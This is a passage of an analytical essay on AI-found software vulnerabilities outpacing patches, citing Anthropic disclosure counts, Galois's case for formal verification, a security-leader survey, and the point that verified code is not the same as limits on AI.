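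Finding software flaws has become easier more quickly than repairing them has. By late May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of open-source projects, and 97 fixes had reached the software. Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 629. The number without a known patch had roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

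The security company Galois argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, as Ammann does, for proving that flaws are absent instead of racing to fix them. Galois specialises in formal methods, so it would benefit if customers agreed. In the short run, though, verification adds repair work, because each failed proof may reveal another bug.

Attacks have increased interest in verified software. The New York Times reporter Cade Metz presents the threat from AI hackers as the reason new companies such as &Truth are trying to verify the world's software, and ARIA has moved its programme towards cybersecurity. There is much weaker evidence that ordinary buyers have become more interested. In a July 2026 survey of more than 80 senior American security leaders, reported by Help Net Security, 37 per cent said the biggest obstacle to a safer software supply chain was finding more flaws than they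 could fix. Only 11 per cent planned to invest next in more detection. They want fewer flaws to deal with, but they could get that without verified software, through faster automatic repair or by using less outside code.

Most of this demand is also for correct software, not for limits on AI. A bank worried about AI hackers might install verified code to read its XML files, a common type of data file. It could still let an unconstrained frontier model read the same files and decide what to do with them.
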